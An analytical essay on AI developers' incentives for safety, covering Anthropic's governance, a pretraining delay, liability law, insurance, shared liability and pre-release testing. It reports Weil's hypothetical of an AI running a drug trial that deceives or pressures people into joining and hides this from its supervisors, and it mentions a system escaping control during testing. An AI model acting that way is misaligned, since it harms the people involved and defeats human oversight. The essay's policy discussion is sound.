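Hart and Zingales also explain how a company with public-spirited shareholders can end up being run purely for profit. If a buyer who plans to run it that way offers a high price, each small shareholder may sell, because refusing alone would not stop the takeover. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). He says Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public forum.

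A founder with most of the votes can refuse a takeover, ignore a falling share price and wait years for a result. But this protection lets the founder pursue selfish aims as freely as generous ones.

### Who can say no at Anthropic?

Anthropic tries to build concern for others into its legal structure by being a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity."

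Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing that Delaware's statute requires, so the victims of a disaster could not use it. Experts told ABC News that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said the real test would come if that benefit became costly.

The stronger safeguard is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has seats for five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The Trust could at first choose one of five directors (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). It now chooses four of seven, and the founders' special share controls the election of the other three (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026).

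A trustee gains nothing from an early release, so θ is zero in the formula. Any concern for strangers, however small, would therefore make a trustee prefer to wait. The design separates control from profit, which longer horizons for ordinary shareholders would not do.

Trustees do not run the company, however. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told Stokel-Walker he had seen no explicit rule that the board must decide whether to release a dangerous model. He called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." The founders helped select the first trustees. The Trust agreement is not public, and *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) presumes that it lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve the Trust.

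Formal power may not be enough either. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but he returned four days later after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. An independent review found that the board acted because of a breakdown in trust, not over AI safety. Still, a board that stopped a profitable release could face the same pressure. An agreement with California's attorney general now explicitly gives OpenAI's safety committee the authority to halt a release.

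Anthropic's seven founders have far more money at stake than the trustees. Each owns about 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price, and has pledged to give away 80 percent of them. A founder who keeps a fifth of the money gains a fifth as much from haste, so a fifth as much concern for strangers would outweigh that gain. Lichtenberg reports that the founders could keep their 50.1 percent of the votes even after giving away 98 percent of their shares.

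But a generous founder may also count the good that the donations would do. Suppose rushing would add $400 million to a founder's gifts, and charities could save one life for every $5,000. The gifts would save 80,000 lives. If rushing also created a 1 percent chance of a disaster that kills a million people, the expected deaths would be 10,000, and a founder who compared only those totals would rush. Gifts of that size could not make up for a 1 percent chance of extinction, which means 82 million expected deaths.

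The founders' control will also end. Their special share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of them left in the company that holds it. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes it hard for investors to replace the board quickly. That would protect the founders' successors too, whatever they care about.

### The pause that Anthropic no longer promises

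Anthropic once committed to pausing development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, even if its rivals carried on. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

Selfish owners would like the conclusion that a company shouldn't stop alone, but a person who cared about everyone equally might accept it too. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example in which things have an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic builds very powerful AI quickly and a 60 percent chance if someone else does, which makes stopping alone a bad bet. The argument is valid, but it depends on two numbers that nobody can check, and the people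 who run Anthropic have both pride and money at stake in the first.

Many critics reject it. In November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organized a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company." The statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organizers also cited the February decision. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster.

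The danger may be close. Anthropic says in its filing that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its own safety policy for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. The threshold is roughly twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra interprets a report by her colleagues at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, as evidence that Anthropic has already crossed it.

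### A delay of six weeks

On November 30, 2026, eleven days after the shares began trading, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes that the company wanted to better secure its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and improve alignment (getting the model to act as people intend). He says that no incident prompted the delay and calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

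Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. The company will try waiting 14 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains why Anthropic slows down but does not stop. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. He also expects responsible practices to spread. When new employees tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies become more interested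 in it. If he is right, a careful founder can influence rivals as well as their own company.

The delay is some evidence that concern for others affects what Anthropic does, since the founders could impose it without asking investors. It would be stronger evidence if it had clearly cost them something, because a selfish owner would also choose a delay that raised the share price. Nolan reports that the shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement, which would be more than $100 billion at the offer-price valuation. Investors may have thought that better security was worth more than six weeks. They may also have been reacting to rumors that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption.

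Outsiders also cannot tell how much work the delay interrupted. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. The staff transfers make that less likely to be the full explanation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes from Anthropic's record that it sometimes does the right thing when that sets it back in the near term, and sometimes does not.

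*Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier”, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to its pretraining run puts off the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose model produced the estimate, thinks it is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The estimate measures only time, so the delay would be worth more if it stopped someone from stealing a model.

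The 14-day wait could do more. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid AI progress, the group expects it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days. While a company waits to use its newest AI model, it can keep using the previous one, which is only slightly less capable.

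In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. None of these delays comes close to a year. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called an earlier slowdown at Anthropic a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down" (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic can lengthen its six-week delay if its safeguards are not ready in January, but it is equally free to end the delay.

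## What would make owners bear more of the loss?

Anthropic's six-week delay rests on the judgment of the people who run the company. Lawmakers who do not want to rely on that judgment can change what the owners stand to lose. They can raise the chance that the company has to pay for a harm (s in the earlier formula) or the wealth that victims can reach (W). They can also charge the company before any harm occurs, or forbid it to release a dangerous model.

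### What the law charges now

Fines for AI companies are small compared with the harms considered here. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Annualizing Anthropic's revenue from the third quarter of 2026, 3 percent would be about $2 billion. California's S.B. 53 requires large AI companies to report their safeguards and the risks of their technology, but it caps fines at $1 million, as Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) note in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*.

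| Law | Largest fine for Anthropic | Share of a $100 billion harm |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | About $2 billion | 2% |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | 0.001% to 0.003% |
| California's S.B. 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.001% |

The two state fines mainly punish companies for failing to publish or report something. A $1 million fine may be enough to make a company publish a report that costs $100,000, but it is no reason to hold back a model that earns billions. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, which is a bigger threat because the company would lose its future profits there.

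Victims can sue as well, but may find it hard to win. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, the law professor Gabriel Weil explains that American victims would usually have to identify a reasonable precaution that the company failed to take, and that not building the system doesn't count as one. Weil therefore wants courts or legislatures to apply strict liability to dangerous AI systems.

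In an earlier analysis, Shavell favored a negligence rule for companies that cannot pay for all the harm they might do, but only if courts know what proper care looks like. Weil prefers strict liability because nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI safe. A company that only has to follow established practice also has little reason to invent safer methods.

Some legislators want to make developers less liable. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) describes a bill that would protect developers from liability for "critical harms" that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, developers would also have to publish safety and transparency reports (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). For a disaster caused by ordinary carelessness, the bill would reduce s to zero, so even patient owners would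 not count the victims' losses. Patient owners would gain more from the bill than impatient ones, because they give more weight to lawsuits that may be years away.

Weil told Fortune that the bill was "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection in return for very little. OpenAI argues that this approach reduces the risk of serious harm while still letting people use the technology.

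In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that private bodies overseen by the government certify developers who volunteer. In return, certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The public would benefit if the certifiers demanded more care than the threat of a lawsuit would. But a certified developer would have no legal reason to do more than the certificate required.

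### Paying for near misses

Courts cannot collect the full cost of a catastrophe from a company that the catastrophe has ruined. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes making companies pay earlier, when a system does a small amount of harm that could easily have been far worse. Courts would award punitive damages on top of compensation for the victims' losses.

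Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives or pressures people into joining and hides this from its human supervisors. The drug then injures 100 participants, causing $100,000 of harm to each, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying this system created a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm on average. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million.

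The award has to be larger if near misses are rare. If only one in ten such deployments led to a lawsuit, an award of $2 billion would charge developers for only a tenth of the risk they created, and the court would have to award $20 billion. More generally, if developers cause R near misses for every catastrophe, each near miss has to cost the company

(H − W) / R

where H − W is the part of the catastrophe that the company could not pay for. Anthropic's owners could lose $1.5 trillion of a $10 trillion harm, which leaves $8.5 trillion. If near misses were ten times as common as catastrophes, each would have to cost $850 billion. Provided the same precautions prevented both, the owners in the earlier example would then spend the full $4.6 billion on care instead of $2.7 billion. If near misses were only twice as common, each would have to cost $4.25 trillion, which the company could not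 pay.

American law does not currently allow such awards. Plaintiffs must prove malice or recklessness to win punitive damages, and courts hesitate to award a high multiple of the victims' losses. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times those losses would satisfy constitutional due process. The punitive damages in Weil's example are 200 times the losses.

Weil replies that punitive damages exist partly because compensation alone may deter too little, and that some precedents support high multiples. He thinks state courts could drop the malice requirement, though legislation is the more likely route. But a state legislature could not remove a constitutional limit, so a new law might not resolve the objection about high multiples.

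It is also hard for a jury to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen. Weil answers that every policy for reducing AI risk relies on such an estimate, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. In AXRP's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he adds that juries' estimates need not be accurate as long as they are not consistently too high or too low, because companies respond to what they expect to pay on average.

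Even if jury awards are right on average, a company can still pay too little when awards approach its whole wealth. Suppose the right award is $1 trillion, and juries award nothing half the time and $2 trillion the other half. A company worth $1.5 trillion would pay only $750 billion on average. Trout (2024) also suspects, in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, that companies would rather spend money on good lawyers than on safety.

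The most worrying objection is that the damages could lead companies to prevent the near misses that warn of a catastrophe without making the catastrophe less likely. A company that must pay $850 billion for a near miss might prevent the next one without fixing the underlying fault, like the company in the earlier example that restored a customer's spreadsheet but didn't repair the agent that had ruined it. Weil acknowledges this risk and would base the award largely on whether the best precautions against the small harm would also have made the catastrophe less likely. That gives companies a reason to repair the underlying fault, if courts can tell which precautions do so. Companies could still hide their failures, as DuPont did.

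Weil also admits that his plan would not work well if developers expected few near misses. He would therefore add an insurance requirement that grows with a system's dangerous abilities.

### Insurance that companies must buy

In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem*, Shavell (2005) imagines a person with $100,000 who has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, he expects to pay $1,000, or 1 percent of his wealth. If the law makes him buy $500,000 of cover, a fair premium is $5,000. Cutting the chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points would save him $100 without insurance and $500 with it.

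Requiring insurance works if the insurer can see how careful the owner is. If it cannot, his premium stays the same whatever he does and the insurer pays for his accidents, so he takes less care than he would without insurance. Requiring him to own a minimum amount of wealth may then work better. Shavell thinks full compulsory insurance suits companies that can borrow to pay the premium, if insurers can observe their care. Insurers could do this for the drillers in Texas by checking their safety records.

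Insurance also makes an impatient owner behave more like a patient one. Suppose releasing a model creates a 1 percent chance of a $10 billion harm, and courts would take ten years to make the company pay. The expected payment is $100 million. An owner who discounts at 15 percent a year counts it as about $25 million today, and one who discounts at 3 percent counts it as about $74 million. An insurer that earns 3 percent a year on its reserves would charge either owner about $74 million in advance, plus its costs and profit.

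An insurance requirement does not help if the company is not liable for the harm, because it then has nothing to insure. Comments on the Institute for Law & AI's website about a California policy report (*Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, 2025) make this point against relying on insurance alone. Illinois's proposal to protect developers from liability would weaken an insurance requirement in the same way.

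Insurers are moving away from covering AI-related damage. State regulators have approved more than 80 percent of their requests to exclude it from companies' policies, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026).

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout proposes that lawmakers require only the few most advanced AI developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, such as biological weapons attacks or attacks on critical infrastructure. Developers could not use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company, because a captive would have no independent reason to be strict. Trout warns against requiring many companies to buy about $100 million of cover for all sorts of AI accidents, because insurers would compete for the business, put little effort into measuring the risk and wait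 to see what went wrong.

Insurers told Trout they might charge 6 to 10 percent of the sum insured for a few hundred million dollars of cover. He expects them to refuse to sell much more than $500 million. Lawmakers would therefore encourage the developers to form a mutual insurer, as nuclear plant owners did, and threaten to make the insurance industry provide the cover if the developers did not. A mutual could borrow engineers from some members to inspect others, and it would return any surplus to its members.

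For a company as rich as Anthropic, $2 billion of insurance adds almost nothing to what victims could collect, since it is 0.02 percent of a $10 trillion harm. The inspections matter more because they would give someone outside the company a financial reason to find its mistakes.

Trout discusses the doubts of Schwarcz and Wolff, who draw on the history of cyber insurance. Insurers have struggled to tell which customers are at greater risk, and AI would be harder still because it changes quickly and most of the experts work for the developers.

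Trout replies that insurers can require a precaution even when they cannot calculate its value. Cyber insurers have required multi-factor authentication, such as a code sent to a phone in addition to a password. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits insurers' worries with helping make it standard. Even a crude premium based on the size of a company's operations would discourage the company from expanding too fast.

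Cyber insurers have also predicted their total losses fairly well. Two large attacks in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $3 billion of insured losses, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32 percent of that year's premiums in claims. But insurers can predict total losses well without rewarding careful customers. Trout found in his own review of cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism that insurers cope with dangers they know about but fail badly with ones they have not imagined. An AI catastrophe could easily be one they have not imagined, so he suggests making insurers search for new threats.

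### Making other people share the bill

Several developers together might be able to pay for a disaster that one could not. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes requiring the other leading developers to pay the rest when one causes a catastrophe and cannot pay in full. Each one's share would depend on how risky it is, judged by figures such as its computing power and AI revenue. Many American insurers already cover one another's customers in this way when one of them fails.

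The five developers in the earlier example could in principle pay $7.5 trillion between them. But the company that caused the disaster would lose no more than it would today, because it would lose everything either way. It would become more careful only if its rivals put pressure on it. Friedman expects them to share safety tools, agree on outside audits and form mutual insurers, like those that many large American law firms have formed. In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, he argues that developers are better placed than regulators to choose the methods.

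If rivals started paying before the guilty company had run out of money, that company would have less to lose. Friedman's simplest answer is to make rivals pay only after the guilty company has nothing left. He would consider exceptions, such as for a guilty company close to a major safety breakthrough, and might make that company repay its rivals over time. But every AI company could claim to be close to a breakthrough.

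The $7.5 trillion would also shrink after a disaster, because investors would probably sell shares in every AI company at once. Weil thinks making several companies jointly liable would raise the largest harm victims could be compensated for by less than a factor of ten.

The American nuclear industry already shares liability on a smaller scale. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and its later amendments, the operator of a nuclear plant buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. Their liability stops there, and the public bears the rest unless Congress provides the money. The insurer, American Nuclear Insurers, employs nuclear engineers who inspect the plants, and adjusts each plant's premium based on what they find.

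Weil objects to using this as a model for AI. Regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so the law can concentrate on compensating victims. Nobody knows how to make very powerful AI safe, so he wants developers to face the full cost. Trout is more willing to accept a high limit, because he doubts that companies take much more care once the possible bill is large enough. In the earlier care example, owners who could lose only $16 billion would spend nothing on care. A limit as low as the nuclear one would therefore be dangerous unless customers or regulators also punished the company.

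Another option is to raise the money from investors in advance. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for AI, like those that insurers use for hurricanes. Investors put money into a separate fund in return for interest from the developer. If a catastrophe happens, the fund pays for the damage and the investors lose their money. This solves one problem described earlier, because a fall in the company's share price doesn't reduce the money in the fund.

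The bonds would be expensive for developers, and the fund would be small. Developers would have to pay investors 10 to 14 percent a year under the proposal's assumption of a 2 percent yearly chance that investors lose everything. If five developers each spent $10 million a year on the bonds, the fund would hold $350 million to $500 million, though the proposal suggests it could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

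An AI catastrophe would also hurt the stock market, so investors would lose on their bonds and shares at the same time. More important for safety, the bonds move the loss from the developer's owners to the bondholders. Owners would become more careful only if a safer company paid less interest. The proposal would tie the interest to an independent safety index, which nobody has built yet.

The most radical proposal would abolish limited liability for harm to outsiders. In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman argued that shareholders should pay whatever the company cannot, in proportion to their shares. Someone who owned a millionth of Anthropic, a stake worth $1.5 million, would owe up to $10 million after a $10 trillion disaster.

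A 1 percent chance of that disaster would take about $100 billion off the company's value as soon as investors learned of it, instead of the $15 billion that shareholders can lose now. Even an investor who planned to sell next month would therefore want the company to be careful.

The people in control might still be unable to pay all they owed. Each of Anthropic's founders owns shares worth about $20 billion and would owe up to about $133 billion. Pension funds, which have little say at Anthropic, would pay a much larger fraction of what they owed. Courts would also have to pursue millions of shareholders in many countries, and investors who feared liability could sell their shares to people no court could reach.

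The table compares how much each arrangement could raise for victims.

| Source of money | Most it could raise | Share of a $10 trillion harm |
|---|---|---|
| First AI catastrophe bonds | $0.5 billion | 0.005% |
| Trout's insurance requirement | $2 billion | 0.02% |
| A pool the size of the nuclear one | $16 billion | 0.16% |
| Everything Anthropic's owners have in the company | $1.5 trillion | 15% |
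| Five such developers together | $7.5 trillion | 75% |
| Shareholders without limited liability | Whatever courts can collect from them | Unknown |

### Why extinction needs rules that come first

Bonds, insurance and shared liability all pay out after the harm, so they would be useless against extinction. Governments could not pay then either, as Trout acknowledges in his 2024 paper. Only a charge imposed before the disaster can make owners take the risk of extinction into account.

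Owners could be charged damages for near misses before an extinction, but these would rarely be enough. To make Anthropic's owners count the $82,000 trillion value of everyone's lives, near misses would have to be about 55,000 times as common as extinction. If they were less common, the damages needed for each one would be more than the company could pay.

Trout proposes requiring every developer to pay the government a fee before training a powerful model. In a regular survey that rewards honest answers, experts, including the developers, would estimate the chance of various disasters. The fee would rise with their estimates, and the government would spend part of the money on safety research. Operators of nuclear plants once paid the government a fee for similar protection, but the fee depended only on the plant's maximum power, so running a plant safely did not lower it.

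If the experts thought a model had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, the expected deaths would be 8,200 and the fee would be $82 billion, which Anthropic could pay from its cash. If they thought the chance was one in 10,000, the fee would be $8.2 trillion, which no AI company could pay. A fee that high would have the same effect as a ban, so a regulator might as well forbid the model directly.

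In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) explain when direct control works better than a charge. In their model, a regulator decides whether a developer may release a system to everyone or must test it on a limited number of users. After seeing the test results, the regulator approves the full release or makes the developer withdraw the system.

Charges may not deter developers who are more optimistic than the public. Suppose each new user gains $100 from a system but causes $200 of expected harm to other people. A developer who had to pay for the harm would not release the system if they estimated the harm correctly, but would if they thought it was only $20 per user. The regulator could instead charge a fee in advance, adjusted to correct for the developer's optimism, but developers would then pretend to be pessimistic to lower it. A limit on the number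 of users works whatever the developer believes.

Guerreiro and colleagues changed their advice between drafts of their paper. In the 2023 draft, they found that neither approval nor testing was enough and recommended testing together with liability, which came close to the best result even when developers could not pay for all the harm. By the March 2025 draft, disagreement about the risk had become central, and testing followed by approval achieved the best result without liability. In the May 2026 version, they keep that conclusion and add that the policy still works when developers have limited liability, whereas charging developers after the harm does not.

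Testing helps only if a mistake can be reversed. If nobody could withdraw a system once people had it, the regulator in the model would have to decide at the start, and would allow only systems whose expected benefits exceeded their expected harm. This would be the case for a system that anyone can download, or one that could escape control during the test. The model also assumes that the regulator wants what is best for the public.

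Companies sometimes limit a release even when no rule requires it. Guerreiro and colleagues mention that Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about the risks before a wider release. But an optimistic company would do this less often than the public would want, and the final decision would still be the company's.

### The case against heavy rules

Weil argues that government agencies understand advanced AI less well than the companies that build it. Agencies can enforce known safety practices, but a company that follows the rules has no further reason to look for better practices. He also blames strict regulation for almost stifling American nuclear power, which has proved much safer than coal or gas. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that large companies may bend rules in their own favor and that the cost of compliance could discourage innovation.

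Delaying a model's release is also expensive. In an essay summarized by SmarterX, Ball warns that companies recover the cost of training a leading model in the first few months after its wide release. Every week the government holds a model back would therefore threaten their business. SmarterX also reports that a safety standard written today could be out of date within two or three months.

Part of that cost comes from losing ground to competitors, which a rule that delayed every company would largely prevent. The public would still have to wait for useful products, and developers in countries without the rule could move ahead. These are good reasons to test only the most capable systems and to keep the tests short, but they do not justify releasing a system whose expected harm exceeds its benefits.

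Liability and testing can also work together. A regulator can forbid activities that could cause more harm than any company could pay for, and the threat of damages can make companies look for dangers that the regulator has missed. Weil wants any new safety law to say explicitly that victims keep the right to sue, because courts sometimes decide that regulation has replaced it.

Patient owners have less reason to fight a rule that requires testing. If the rule postponed all of a company's profits by a year, owners who discount at 15 percent would lose about 13 percent of the company's value, and owners who discount at 3 percent would lose about 3 percent. But if the rule let a foreign rival take the lead permanently, patient owners might fight it hardest, because the lead is worth most to them.
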